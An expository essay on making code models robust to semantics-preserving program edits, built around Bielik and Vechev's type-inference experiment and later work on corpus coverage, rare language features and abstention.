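# Robust Code Models: Broad Training Data or Automatic Discovery of Program Modifications

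## What the question asks

A code model is a machine-learning model that takes a program's text or structure as input and either predicts some property of the program or writes code. Programmers mostly meet such models as completion tools and coding assistants, but researchers have also trained them to find bugs, summarise a function in a sentence, and infer types. A type is the kind of value that an expression stands for, such as a number or a string of text. JavaScript programmers do not write types down, so a tool that warns about misused values has to infer them first. A conventional static analyser does this with rules written by experts, while a code model uses patterns learned from its training corpus, a collection of programs together with the correct types.

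A model can score well on ordinary programs and still fail when somebody rewrites one of them in a way that should make no difference. Bielik and Vechev (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness for Code*, illustrated this with a short JavaScript function that reads a colour code:

```
(hex, radix) => {
  v = parseInt(hex.substring(1), radix);
  red = v >> 16;
}
```

The function drops the first character of the text in `hex`, converts the rest to a number in the base `radix`, and shifts that number to get the red component. In the illustration, the model predicts five types correctly, including string for `hex.substring`, each with a confidence of at least 0.9. It abstains on the two parameters. Renaming `hex` to `color` throughout changes no types in the program, yet the model then wrongly labels `color` a number and `color.substring` a boolean (a true-or-false value), both with confidence 0.9.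 It still labels `parseInt` and `v` as numbers, but its confidence drops from 1.0 to 0.6 and 0.4.

The renamed function is an adversarial example, a validly modified program on which the model gives a wrong answer. The term comes from image recognition, where pixel changes too slight for a person to notice can alter the label a model assigns. *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (2019) points out that every edit to code is perceptible, so the requirement for code is instead that the right answer stay the same. In one of the paper's examples, renaming the variable `destination` to the meaningless `scsqbhj` changes the model's prediction from "Destination" to "SourceType".

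Security researchers class such inputs as evasion attacks. *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) separates these from poisoning attacks, in which the attacker tampers with the training. But such inputs can also arise without an attacker, because a type-inference model runs again every time the programmer edits the file, and programmers often rename things.

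The hex example is probably out of date. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, gave three language models 317 variables whose types can be determined from the surrounding code, then replaced each name with a placeholder or a misleading name. Accuracy changed by between −3.2 and +2.2 percentage points, and none of the differences from the original names was statistically significant. The weakness remains on other tasks, though. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, asked models to predict the output of short Python functions, then renamed the identifiers at random, using common names from real projects. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 99.24% to 75.75%. Gemini 3 Pro started from the same score and fell only to 98.37%, so a high score on unmodified programs is a poor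 guide to which model will stay accurate when the programs are modified.

### Which modifications count

A program modification is a rule that turns one program into another, and two classes matter here. A semantics-preserving modification leaves the program's behaviour unchanged. Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, define this to mean that, on every possible input, the old and the new code return the same value or raise the same exception, have the same externally observable effects, and either both halt or both run forever. A label-preserving modification may change the program's behaviour but must leave the correct answer for the task (the "label") unchanged.

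Renaming `hex` to `color` preserves both the program's semantics and its labels for type inference. Changing the `16` in the last line to `8` preserves only the labels, because the function computes a different number for `red` but every type stays the same. This is why Bielik and Vechev call the label-preserving modifications a strict superset of the semantics-preserving ones. They chose the larger class because, for many properties, the task does not require identical behaviour. Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020) worked on the same problem at the same time in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, but used the narrower class, as sequences of semantics-preserving transformations.

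How much larger the label-preserving class is than the semantics-preserving class depends on the task. If the model has to predict a program's output, as in the experiment by Spiess and colleagues, changing a constant usually changes the right answer, so the label-preserving class is only slightly larger. It contains the whole semantics-preserving class because Bielik and Vechev require a semantics-preserving modification to keep the label as well. Without that requirement, a model that suggests variable names would be an exception, since renaming a variable changes the correct answer but not the program's behaviour.

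Staying within even the narrow class is harder than it looks. Renaming is safe when no other code looks up the name, and Shen and colleagues had to exclude names that can affect how a running program finds things. Mahmud and colleagues list further problems in Python. Changing `a + b` to `b + a` is harmless for numbers but joins strings in the wrong order. A rewritten loop that calls the built-in function `next` breaks if the module has defined its own `next`. Some programs inspect their own structure, so even an assignment whose value is never used can change what they do. These are corner cases, meaning rare uses or combinations of language features (a language's constructs and built-in behaviours) in which the usual rule gives the wrong answer. They can mislead the person writing the modifications as well as the model.

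### The two losses

Training adjusts a model to make some average error small. In ordinary training that average is

```
E_(x,y)~D [ ℓ( f(x), y ) ]
```

Here x is one sample, which for Bielik and Vechev is a program and a position in it, so one program supplies many samples. The correct label for that position is y. The model is f, and f(x) is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible labels. The loss ℓ measures how bad those probabilities are when y is correct. A standard choice is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to y. The samples come from the distribution D, and E is the expected value, which in practice is the average over the training corpus.

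Adversarial training replaces this with the adversarial loss:

```
E_(x,y)~D [ max_(δ ⊆ Δ(x)) ℓ( f(x + δ), y ) ]
```

The modification space Δ(x) is the set of modifications that may be applied to x. Each δ is an ordered sequence of these modifications, and x + δ is the resulting sample. If the modifications move the position in question, for example by inserting a statement above it, x + δ contains the updated position. The "max" selects the sequence that is worst for the current model, which then trains on the modified program instead of the original.

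The hex example shows how large the difference can be, if we treat the model's confidences as probabilities. Before the renaming, the model gave "string" a probability of 0.9 for `hex.substring`, so the loss was −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. After the renaming, it gave "boolean" 0.9, which leaves at most 0.1 for "string" and makes the loss at least 2.3. Ordinary training on this sample uses the first loss, which leaves almost nothing to correct. If its search finds the renaming, adversarial training uses the second loss, which is more than twenty times as large.

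The same y appears inside and outside the maximum because the modifications preserve the label, so the correct answer is already known for every program the search produces. Bielik and Vechev also allow modifications that change the label, but the user must then supply an oracle, a procedure that computes the new answer by analysing or running the program. They warn that oracles usually take a lot of effort to design and a lot of computation to run.

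### What the tests measure

Accuracy is the share of N unmodified test samples on which the model's most probable label is the right one. Robustness asks for much more:

```
accuracy   = (1/N) · Σ 1[ f(x) = y ]
robustness = (1/N) · Σ 1[ f(x + δ) ∈ {y, abstain} for every δ ⊆ Δ(x) ]
```

In these two lines, f(x) is the single label the model predicts, and 1[…] equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A sample counts as robust only if the model is correct or abstains under every modification. With a confidence threshold of 0.9, the renamed colour function fails on `color.substring`, where the model is confidently wrong, and passes on `v`, where the model abstains because its confidence is only 0.4. A model that always abstained would score 100% and be useless, so a robustness figure should be reported with the abstention rate.

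Nobody can try every δ when the modifications may add code without limit. Testers try a finite number and report the share of samples for which none of them produced a wrong answer. Searching harder or allowing more kinds of modification can lower this figure but not raise it. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of modifications matters in a test of agents that look for security flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 63.3% of tasks with the original code and on 45.0% after the rewrites usual in this research, such as renaming and inserting dead code. After changes modelled on real developers' commits, it succeeded on 36.8%, so a tester using only the usual rewrites would have missed 8.2 points of the 26.5-point drop.

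Many newer experiments report an average over modified programs, which is a less strict measure than robustness. Mahmud and colleagues chose variants of a code repository at random, rather than searching for the worst one, and found that coding agents resolved up to 6.7 percentage points fewer issues. They present this as a lower bound on the damage, since an adversary who picked the variants could only increase it. The gap between the two measures can be large. When Spiess and colleagues varied programs' inputs but not their code, GPT-5.2 predicted 79.61% of the outputs correctly, but it got every output right for only 56.14% of the programs.

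### The remark and the programs it concerns

Bielik and Vechev combined adversarial training with abstention and a method that removes irrelevant parts of the input. In its strictest setting, their system was wrong on only two test samples. Both contained code structure that was absent from the training corpus and that no modification in Δ(x) covered. They concluded that it is important for the training samples to be varied enough to cover every language feature and corner case in real programs, or for the modifications to be "expressive enough such that these can be discovered automatically during training".

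The programs a model may meet fall into three groups, according to their relation to the training corpus. Some resemble programs in the corpus, such as another helper function that parses a colour string, written by another programmer in much the same way. Others are reachable, meaning that a sequence of allowed modifications can turn a seed program in the corpus into them, as the `color` version is reachable from the `hex` version. The rest are neither. For example, a corpus may contain no generators, which are JavaScript functions that hand back their results one at a time. Calling a generator yields an iterator object, whatever type of value is in its return statement, so the usual rule for guessing the type of a call gives the wrong answer. If the allowed modifications only rename things and swap constants, they leave a program's structure unchanged, so no sequence of them can produce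 a generator.

Reachability has an exact definition once the corpus and Δ(x) are fixed, but resemblance is a matter of degree, and a program can both resemble the corpus and be reachable from it. The model can still be wrong about programs in either group. It can err on a familiar program because it learned a pattern badly, or on a reachable one because the search missed the modification that leads there. The 2020 remark is about programs in neither group, and both of its routes would reduce their number. Collecting more programs expands what the model has seen directly, while adding modification rules expands what training can reach from the programs it already has.

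### Necessary, sufficient, or possible at all

Bielik and Vechev wrote "important", which is weaker than "necessary", and I would not read the remark as a claim of necessity. That claim would mean that a model cannot be right everywhere unless the corpus contains every feature and corner case or the modifications can reach them. Two errors cannot establish this. They show that a model may fail on uncovered structure, but to tell whether it must fail, we would also need to know how often the model was right on other samples with equally unfamiliar structure. The definition of robustness also allows a model to be robust without such coverage, by abstaining on everything unfamiliar. The model got the two samples wrong because it had not seen anything like them and answered anyway.

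Whether either approach is sufficient is a separate question. For training data, the hex example indicates that having a feature in the corpus is not enough, because the model also has to learn the right rule from it. Parameters, method calls and numbers are very common in JavaScript, but a model can train on thousands of each and still rely on the name `hex`. For modifications, a path must exist from some seed program to the corner case, the search must find that path during training, and the new program must have a correct label. The label is a particular problem for corner cases. Turning an ordinary function into a generator, for example, changes the type of every call to it, so the old labels for those calls are wrong and training on the new program requires an oracle to supply correct ones.

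The word "all" is easier to satisfy for language constructs than for corner cases. A programming language has a finite list of constructs, which its specification sets out. Corner cases come from combinations, and those grow quickly. 100 features form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, even without counting libraries or code elsewhere in the project. Bielik and Vechev also note that predicting a property of programs is usually an undecidable problem, which means no algorithm solves it correctly for every program. A complete list of cases with a mechanical rule for each would be such an algorithm, so no such list can exist for those properties. Their own experiment had an easier target, because the correct types came from the TypeScript compiler, which works from a finite set of rules. "All the features" could there mean every rule in the compiler, though a corpus would still have to show enough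 of the ways the rules interact.

Finally, the "or" in the original sentence does not rule out using both routes. Bielik and Vechev used a corpus and modifications together. Someone with a fixed budget may still have to choose between collecting another thousand programs and writing another modification rule, but that choice depends on costs and can differ by language or task. The routes also depend on each other. Every modification starts from a seed program, so adding a generator to the corpus also makes available all the generators that the existing rules can make from it.

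## The type-inference experiment behind the question

The remark about language features and corner cases comes at the end of an experiment on 3,000 JavaScript and TypeScript programs. TypeScript is a version of JavaScript in which programmers can write types down, so its compiler can supply the correct types. Bielik and Vechev collected the programs from the most popular projects on GitHub and split them equally into training, validation and test sets. They dropped files with fewer than 100 or more than 3,000 tokens (single words or symbols). They also kept each project inside a single set and removed near-duplicates, which made up about 10% of the files. These last two steps matter because a test program copied from a training project would reveal little about how a model handles unfamiliar code.

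The compiler worked out a type for every variable, constant and intermediate expression, so `x + y` supplies three samples. The 1,000 training programs yielded 139,915 samples, the validation programs 223,912 and the test programs 121,153. There were nine labels: string, number, boolean, void (no value), four types for functions that return one of these, and "other" for everything else. In the training logs that Bielik and Vechev published with their code, "other" is the correct answer for 62% of the validation samples, so a network that always predicted it could seem passable on accuracy alone. Functions returning a string, a number or a boolean together make up about 0.5%, so a network could get every one of them wrong with hardly any effect on its accuracy. The coarse labels also hide some corner cases, such as the iterator object that a generator returns, which is labelled "other".

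The experiment used five kinds of neural network. Two of them, an LSTM with attention and DeepTyper, an earlier network built for type inference, are recurrent networks, which read the program as a sequence. The other three, a graph convolutional network (GCN), a gated graph neural network (GGNN) and a graph transformer, read the program as a graph made from its syntax tree plus extra links, for example between successive uses of the same variable. Information travels along these links in steps, and the three networks differ mainly in how each point in the graph combines the information from its neighbours. All five networks are tiny by the standards of 2026. The LSTM took about two minutes to train on one graphics card and about 15 minutes to test against modified programs.

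In adversarial training, the search tried 20 modifications of each sample, drawn from renamings, changed constants and a few structural edits. In testing, it tried 1,300, or 65 times as many. According to the published commands, these were 1,000 renamings and 300 changes to parts of the syntax tree.

### Learning to abstain

Many samples don't contain enough information for a model to infer a type. A parameter called `data`, in a function that nothing in the file calls, might hold almost anything. A network that has to pick a label will rely on whatever clue is available, often a name, and renaming can then remove that clue. Bielik and Vechev therefore let the network decline to predict a type, using a method that other researchers had developed for image recognition and similar tasks.

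The network gets one extra label, "abstain", and divides its probability among ten options instead of nine. The loss changes to give credit for abstaining:

```
ordinary loss    =  −ln( p_y )
abstention loss  =  −ln( o · p_y + p_abstain )
```

Here p_y is the probability the network gives to the correct label, p_abstain is the probability it gives to abstaining, and o sets how much a correct answer is worth compared with an abstention. Suppose o is 1 and the network gives "string" 0.60, "boolean" 0.05, "abstain" 0.30, and the other labels a total of 0.05. If "string" is correct, the loss is −ln 0.90, or about 0.11. If "boolean" is correct, it is −ln 0.35, or about 1.05. Moving all the probability to "abstain" would reduce the loss to zero in both cases.

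We can think of o as the odds in a bet. Moving probability from "abstain" to a single guess lowers the expected loss only if the guess has a better than 1/o chance of being right. At o = 9, almost any guess better than chance is worth making. At o = 2, the guess has to be right more than half the time, and at o = 1, only a certain answer does as well as abstaining.

If o were 1 from the start, the network could reach zero loss by abstaining on everything, and would then have nothing left to learn. Training therefore starts with o equal to the number of labels, which pushes the network to predict labels, and gradually lowers o to 1. By then the network has learned many correct answers. Those it gives with near certainty add almost nothing to the loss, so there is little pressure to replace them with abstentions, while the less certain ones shift towards abstention.

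After training, the model answers only if its certainty about a sample, 1 − p_abstain, is at least the threshold h. In the example, the certainty is 0.70, so the model abstains if h = 0.9 and answers "string" if h = 0.6. Training does not use h, so its value can be chosen afterwards to reach a target accuracy. The strictest target was 100%, meaning that every answer the model gives should be right.

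### A sequence of models

A strict model answers only a minority of samples. To raise the number, Bielik and Vechev trained further models on what was left over. Each round runs as follows:

1. Train a network that can abstain, to get a rough idea of which samples it can answer with confidence.
2. Remove the links in the program graph that those answers do not need, then continue with adversarial training on the smaller graphs. Repeat until the graphs stop shrinking.
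3. Set the threshold h to reach the target accuracy.
4. Write the types of the answered samples into the programs, take those samples out of the training data, and start a new round with the rest.

The process stops when a new model abstains on every remaining sample. If the user wants a type for every sample, a final model that cannot abstain predicts types for the rest.

The fourth step makes a sequence of models better than one model used several times. In the colour function, the first model might determine only that `parseInt(…)` returns a number. The second model receives the program with that type added, so for `v = parseInt(…)` it needs to learn only the simple rule that the left side of an assignment has the type of the right side. A conventional static analyser works in much the same way, applying its rules repeatedly until no new types appear. In the first version of the paper,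 with a target accuracy of 99%, a single model answered 18% of the samples and a sequence of twelve answered 38.75%.

During training, the types written into the programs are correct, but on a new program they are the earlier models' predictions, and a wrong prediction gives every later model incorrect information. This is probably a good reason to require near-perfect accuracy from the early models, even if they make no prediction for most samples.

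### Results

Without abstention or the sequence of models, the networks were accurate but fragile. The figures below are median percentages over three training runs, from the results Bielik and Vechev released with the code.

| Network | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, adversarial training | Robustness, ordinary training | Robustness, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 88.17 | 87.50 | 44.95 | 51.93 |
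| DeepTyper | 88.38 | 87.08 | 52.42 | 55.15 |
| GCN | 82.56 | 81.90 | 49.11 | 49.34 |
| GGNN | 86.64 | 86.07 | 52.05 | 57.86 |
| Graph transformer | 89.28 | 88.31 | 47.41 | 50.02 |

The most accurate network, the graph transformer, has the second-lowest robustness under ordinary training. Adversarial training alone raises robustness by 0.2 to 7 points and lowers accuracy by 0.6 to 1.3 points. The smallest robustness gain, for the GCN, is too small to distinguish from variation between runs, since the robustness of its adversarially trained runs had a standard deviation of about 3 points. The LSTM's gain of 7 points is much larger than the spread between its runs.

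A sample fails if even one of 1,300 modifications produces a wrong type, so robustness can be about 50% even when the network makes errors on far fewer than half of all modified programs. If each modification had an independent 1-in-2,000 chance of producing a wrong type, 48% of samples would fail. Real modifications are far from independent, but a programmer who renames one variable is still much less likely to cause an error than the robustness figure suggests.

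The full method, applied to the GGNN and made to answer every sample, reached 87.7% accuracy and 67.0% robustness. Robustness was 9 points higher than with adversarial training alone, and accuracy was slightly higher. The share of correct answers that stayed correct under every modification was about 60% after ordinary training, 67% after adversarial training and 76% with the full method, which still leaves almost a quarter that at least one modification can break.

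With the graph transformer, the strictest target and the option to abstain, the method declined to answer on about 70% of the samples. It was right on 99.93% of those it answered, and its robustness was 99.98%.

A model can achieve near-perfect robustness just by abstaining, so it matters whether it keeps giving its correct answers when the program changes. In an experiment in the first version of the paper, an LSTM that could abstain, but had no adversarial training or smaller graphs, answered 8.5% of the samples. Modifications hardly ever made it give a wrong type, but only 0.13% of its correct answers stayed correct under all of them, because for nearly every sample some modification made it abstain. A graph transformer with all the components answered 24.1% of the samples, and 95.9% of its correct answers stayed correct under every modification tested. The full method's near-perfect score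 therefore reflects stable answers, at least on the samples it answered.

### The errors that were left

The remark is based on the wrong answers this near-perfect model gave. The first version of the paper reports two, the number given above, while the final version reports "several samples". We can estimate the number better from the percentages, with one assumption about the size of the test.

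The log that Bielik and Vechev published for a run of the full method covers 25,120 of the 121,153 test samples. If they scored the near-perfect model on the same 25,120, it answered about 29.4% of them, or roughly 7,400, and got 0.07% of those wrong, which is about five answers. They also report a single sample, which they put at 0.01%, on which the model first abstained and then gave a wrong type after a modification. One in about 17,700 abstentions is 0.006%, which rounds to 0.01%. On the full test set it would be one in about 85,500, which rounds to zero, so the assumption looks sound. Adding this sample to the five wrong answers gives six failures in 25,120, which matches the reported robustness of 99.98%. If they used the full test set instead, the model gave about 25 wrong answers.

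Five errors are too few to estimate reliably how often unfamiliar structure misleads a model. Even if the errors were independent, five in 7,400 would be compatible with a true error rate of about 0.02% to 0.16%. They may well not be independent, because the test programs supply about 121 samples each. At that rate, 25,120 samples would come from around 200 programs, and one file that uses an odd construct several times could account for all five errors. Bielik and Vechev do not name the constructs or say how many programs were involved.

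The five errors are also an unusual selection, because the model had already abstained on the 70% of samples where its confidence was lowest. Some of those samples probably contained unfamiliar structure too, in which case abstention dealt with the problem, but the paper does not sort the abstentions by cause. The remaining errors are cases where unfamiliar code looked familiar enough for a confident answer. Such failures are important, and perhaps the most dangerous for a user who trusts the tool, but they are a small part of what goes wrong.

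When the model had to answer everything, 8,301 of the 25,120 test samples failed the robustness test. The model was wrong on 3,087 of these even before the program was modified. On the other 5,214, it was right at first but wrong after a kind of modification already used in training. The paper does not trace any of these failures to missing language features. Adding new kinds of modification is not the obvious remedy for the 5,214, because the existing kinds were enough to cause those failures.

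The explanation for the five errors is plausible, but it was made after the fact. A fairly simple test would be to add a few programs with the missing structure to the training set, retrain, and check whether the errors disappear. A second test would leave the training set alone and add a modification rule that produces the structure. Comparing the results, with equal resources spent on each, would give some evidence about which route is better. Bielik and Vechev ran neither test, and no experiment in the paper compares the effect of a more diverse corpus with that of more expressive modifications.

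### Ten times as many programs

The closest thing to such a comparison is a test of dataset size, reported in the first version of the paper. Bielik and Vechev enlarged the training set about tenfold, to 10,000 programs, and kept the validation and test programs the same. The supplement to the final version announces a test of dataset size, but its appendix doesn't include one.

These results should be kept separate from the ones above. The first version tested 230 modifications per sample and reported a robustness of 83.8% for the full method, while the final version tested 1,300 and reported 67.0%. A more thorough test would lower the score. But the robustness of the LSTM that reads syntax trees rose from about 4% to 45%, so something else must have changed too. The final version's LSTM also has an attention mechanism, which may explain part of the increase.

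Within the first version, the figures for the graph transformer can be set side by side:

| Training of the graph transformer | Accuracy | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 programs, ordinary | 89.33% | 54.86% |
| 1,000 programs, adversarial | 90.30% | 54.30% |
| 10,000 programs, ordinary | 93.36% | 54.37% |
| 10,000 programs, adversarial | 93.41% | 56.92% |

Training on more programs raised accuracy by three to four points regardless of the training method. Neither the larger corpus nor adversarial training improved robustness on its own, but together they added about two points. Bielik and Vechev concluded that a large and diverse dataset matters for accuracy but is insufficient for robustness, and the table supports both conclusions for this network and task.

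These four rows weakly suggest that the remark's two routes work better in combination. The two-point difference is small, given that the robustness of the final version's graph transformers had a standard deviation of 0.5 to 1 point across training runs. The table also doesn't test the routes directly. Nobody measured whether the 10,000 programs contain more language features or rarer combinations of them, and every adversarial run uses the same set of modifications, so their expressiveness never changes. Adversarial training also enlarges the training data, because it draws new modifications on each pass through the corpus. By the paper's estimate, this enlarges the data by up to a factor of 100, more than the tenfold growth in programs, yet adversarial training on the small corpus did not improve robustness.

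The larger corpus offered a direct check on the remark. If missing structure caused the two errors counted in the first version, some of the 9,000 extra programs might have contained that structure, and the errors might have gone away. The paper does not report whether they did.

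## How much a training corpus covers

A larger corpus can make a model more robust by including constructs that a smaller one lacks, such as whatever structure caused the last errors in the 2020 experiment. It can also break a misleading pattern. If almost every parameter called `hex` in the training programs holds a string, a network lowers its loss by relying on the name. Adding many programs in which `hex` holds a number or an object makes the name a poor predictor, so the network has to learn from how the program uses the value.

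Collecting more programs from the same source adds rare constructs slowly and may not weaken the correlation between a variable's name and its type. If 95% of the parameters called `hex` on GitHub are strings, the share will be about 95% in a sample of 1,000 programs and in a sample of 10,000. The larger sample has more exceptions, but guessing the type from the name will still be right about 95% of the time. This may be why, with ordinary training, using ten times as many programs made Bielik and Vechev's graph transformer more accurate but no more robust. To weaken the correlation, someone has to either select programs that break it or rename the variables.

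### What to count

Anyone who wants a corpus with every language feature and corner case needs a list to check it against. The choice of list matters, as this JavaScript object shows:

```
const counter = {
  n: 0,
  next() { return this.n + 1; },
  prev: () => this.n - 1
};
```

When a program calls `counter.next()`, `this` refers to `counter`, so `this.n` is a number. The arrow function `prev` has no `this` of its own and uses the surrounding code's `this`, which probably has no `n`. A model that treats `next` and `prev` alike will give `this.n` the wrong type in `prev`.

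The easiest list to make is of node types. A parser turns a program into a syntax tree, whose nodes have types such as "function declaration", and coverage is the share of these types that occur in the corpus. But `this` has the same node type in `next` and `prev`, so a corpus could reach 100% coverage without any arrow functions that use `this`. Some features have no node type of their own. In ESTree, a common tree format for JavaScript, a generator is an ordinary function node with a flag set. Comparing corpora in different languages also requires shared categories. *LLM-Aided Customizable Profiling of Code Data Based On Programming Language Concepts* (2025) describes a method in which language models write rules for finding concepts such as packages and functions in syntax trees. The rules averaged 90.33% accuracy even when the example language had a similar style of syntax, so the resulting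 profile of a corpus contains errors.

Grammar rules give a finer list. The JavaScript grammar has several ways to access part of an object, including `x[i]` and `x.name`, and counting rules shows which of them a corpus lacks. But a grammar defines only what programmers can write, not what `this` refers to, so the count also misses the difference between `next` and `prev`.

Counting combinations would catch it, because "`this` inside an arrow function" would be counted as its own item. However, there can be too many combinations to cover. *Improving Testsuites via Instrumentation*, which deals with grammars for human languages, defines coverage both for single alternatives in a grammar and for their interactions. It concludes that complete interaction coverage is infeasible, since rules can contain themselves and so produce infinitely many combinations. A practical measure has to limit the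 size of the combinations it counts, for example to pairs, and then it misses corner cases that need three features.

Most combinations also make no difference to the answer. One way to find those that do comes from software testing. *Directed Grammar-Based Test Generation* (2025) links grammar rules, singly and in combination, to the functions that run when a program processes an input containing them. For type inference, that program could be the TypeScript compiler. If a combination triggers part of the type checker that nothing else does, it is a good candidate for a corner case.

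Library calls need a separate list, because a language's grammar doesn't specify that `parseInt` returns a number. Counting which functions programs call doesn't measure how they call them. `JSON.parse` can return a number, a string or an object, depending on the text it reads, so one example of it covers little. Private code is another gap. *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* (2025) points out that in codebases with custom libraries, many functions appear only a few times, and a public corpus is unlikely to contain them at all.

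The sections of a language specification come closest to what Bielik and Vechev seem to have meant. The JavaScript specification describes each operation as an algorithm with numbered steps. Researchers have made these algorithms executable, so they can record which steps a program executes. One step checks whether a function has its own `this`, and `prev` fails that check while `next` passes it.

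Park, An and colleagues (2021), in *JEST*, used this kind of record to generate test programs. Their tool finds the shortest piece of code for each symbol in the grammar, combines the pieces into small programs, and then alters them to reach steps that none has reached yet. The 1,700 programs it produced covered 97.78% of the syntax and 87.70% of the semantics in the 2020 edition of the specification. JavaScript's official conformance suite, Test262, covered 91.61% of the statements and 82.91% of the branches. So even a suite that people wrote to test the language, and that could also serve as training data, missed about one branch in six. *Systematic Generation of Conformance Tests for JavaScript* (2021) reports that newly generated tests raised Test262's coverage of the code in JavaScript interpreters by up to 15%.

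A thousand files from ordinary projects probably cover less of the specification than Test262 does, since their programmers had no reason to try every branch. But Park and colleagues measured test suites, not training corpora. Measuring a corpus this way would be harder because the programs have to run, and many files don't run outside their project. The specification also leaves out most libraries and can contain errors. The tool found 27 of them, along with 44 bugs in JavaScript engines.

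### Rare features and rarer pairs

Suppose that a feature occurs in 1 program in 10,000 and that we draw programs independently. The probability that none of n programs contains it is

```
(1 − 1/10,000)^n  ≈  e^(−n/10,000)

n = 1,000:      about 0.90
n = 100,000:    about 0.00005
```

The smaller corpus probably lacks the feature, while the larger one contains it about ten times. Two such features that occur independently appear together in 1 program in 100 million, so the probability that 100,000 programs never include the pair is e^(−0.001), or about 0.999. For a 95% chance of containing at least one program with the pair, the corpus would need about 300 million programs.

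If a language has 100 features this rare, a corpus of 100,000 programs has a better than 99% chance of containing all of them. But we should expect it to contain only about five of their 4,950 pairs, or about 0.1%.

The same arithmetic makes the 2020 errors less surprising. With 1,000 programs each for training and testing, a feature found in 1 program in 10,000 has about a 0.09 probability of appearing in the test set but not the training set. With 100 such features, we would expect about nine to appear only in the test set. If the training set grew to 10,000 programs, we would still expect three or four.

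Files from one project share their authors' habits, so they are not independent draws, and 100,000 files from a few hundred projects contain less variety than the calculation assumes. Features are also correlated. Programmers often use generators together with the loops that read from them, so that pair is much more common than chance would suggest, while other pairs rarely occur. A network may also need more than one example to learn from.

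A feature that is rare in individual programs can still come up often in use. Mahmud and colleagues met this problem when they rewrote whole repositories. One rewritten copy can contain thousands of changes, so a rule that is unsafe only in rare cases will probably be unsafe somewhere in it. A type-inference tool that labels every expression in a large project has the same problem.

### Accuracy on rare code

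Zhou, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *The Devil is in the Tails*, measured how unevenly correct answers are distributed in three tasks and how this affects accuracy. They split each test set into a half with common answers and a half with rare ones. The table shows their results for CodeT5, an early language model for code that they trained further on each task.

| Task | Labels that make up half the data | Accuracy, common half | Accuracy, rare half |
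|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest library calls | 213 of 99,317 | 51.5% | 38.8% |
| Revise code after a review | 272 of 42,825 | 24.6% | 8.1% |
| Name the type of flaw that a security patch fixes | 6 of 113 | 81.6% | 50.7% |

In the results, accuracy was 30% to 254% higher on the common half of the labels than on the rare half. The abstract describes the models as 30% to 254% worse on rare labels, but accuracy can't fall by more than 100%.

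Rarity probably doesn't explain the whole difference in the first two tasks. Zhou and colleagues ranked the samples by adding up 1/frequency for every library call or edit in the correct answer. Long answers have more terms to add, so they tend to fall in the rare half. They are also harder to reproduce exactly, as the score required. The security task avoids this problem because each sample has a single label, and the gap there was still 31 points.

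Giving rare examples more weight in training did little to help. Zhou and colleagues tried a loss that gives more weight to samples the model handles poorly. In the first two tasks, it lowered accuracy on the rare half for every model, by 0.9 to 9.2 points. In the security task, this loss and a second weighting method changed accuracy on the rare half by between −1.2 and +3.8 points. Reweighting adds no new examples, and a network may need different ones to find the general rule. A separate classifier recognised whether a sample belonged to the rare half with 66.7% to 84.4% accuracy, which could help a model decide when to abstain.

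More recent work has tested language models on whole programming languages that are rare. Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (*No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, 2026) translated 227 hard programming tasks into nine languages and gave them to four models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini. Python and Java each have around 20 million public repositories on GitHub. Five less common languages have between 22,200 (Racket) and 981,000 (R), and two new ones, Gleam and MoonBit, have 2,900 and 400. The models solved about 59–89% of the tasks in Python and Java, 27–84% in the five less common languages, and 0–1% in Gleam and MoonBit.

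The overlap between the first two ranges suggests that a language can have far fewer repositories than Python and still have enough for good results. With almost no code to train on, models score near zero. When Giagnorio and colleagues trained models further on the little Gleam and MoonBit code they could find, the share of solved tasks rose to about 15%. They then added the difference in weights between a model trained to follow instructions and the same model without that training, and the share rose above 25%. This second gain required no additional Gleam or MoonBit code, so part of the low score was due to something other than coverage.

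*Teaching LLMs a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a similar benefit for Pharo, another uncommon language. Training on Pharo code raised the score of a small model, Qwen2.5 Coder 3B, from 71.48% to 83.73% on one completion benchmark. Before this training, syntax errors made up 65.6% of the failed completions by the study's five models. The training cut syntax errors by about a third.

These results are only indirect evidence about rare features. A model that meets one unfamiliar construct in a familiar language can still use the syntax, libraries and idioms it knows, which it can't do in an unfamiliar language. Rare languages may also be harder in themselves. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models on 80 problems in deliberately awkward languages, such as Brainfuck, which has only eight commands. The best models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript, but no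 model solved more than 11.2% in any of the awkward languages, even with examples or error messages from an interpreter.

Scarcity alone doesn't explain the order of those results. Befunge-98, with 86 tagged repositories on GitHub, had the best score, 11.2%. Brainfuck, with 2,028, reached 6.2%, and Whitespace, with 125, scored zero. The evidence against any link with popularity is even weaker. *A Multi-Language Object-Oriented Programming Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that one model did better in PHP than in the more widely used Java, but the scores were 2.35% and 2.05%, too low to conclude much from.

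Within months, a follow-up, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming*, got different results with agents that could edit files and run their code. The strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate code in the unfamiliar language instead of writing it directly. According to *The Metaprogramming Reflex* (2026), GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems across four of the languages, while Kimi K2.5 solved 11.3%. A capable agent can therefore make up for missing training data if it can run what it writes, but a type-inference model that answers in a single pass cannot do this.

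### Very large corpora

Modern language models train on far more code than the 1,000 programs used in 2020. That may have been enough to make them robust to misleading names in type inference, since such names hardly affected the three language models that Shen and colleagues tested. For other tasks and modifications, it is harder to tell what the data contributed.

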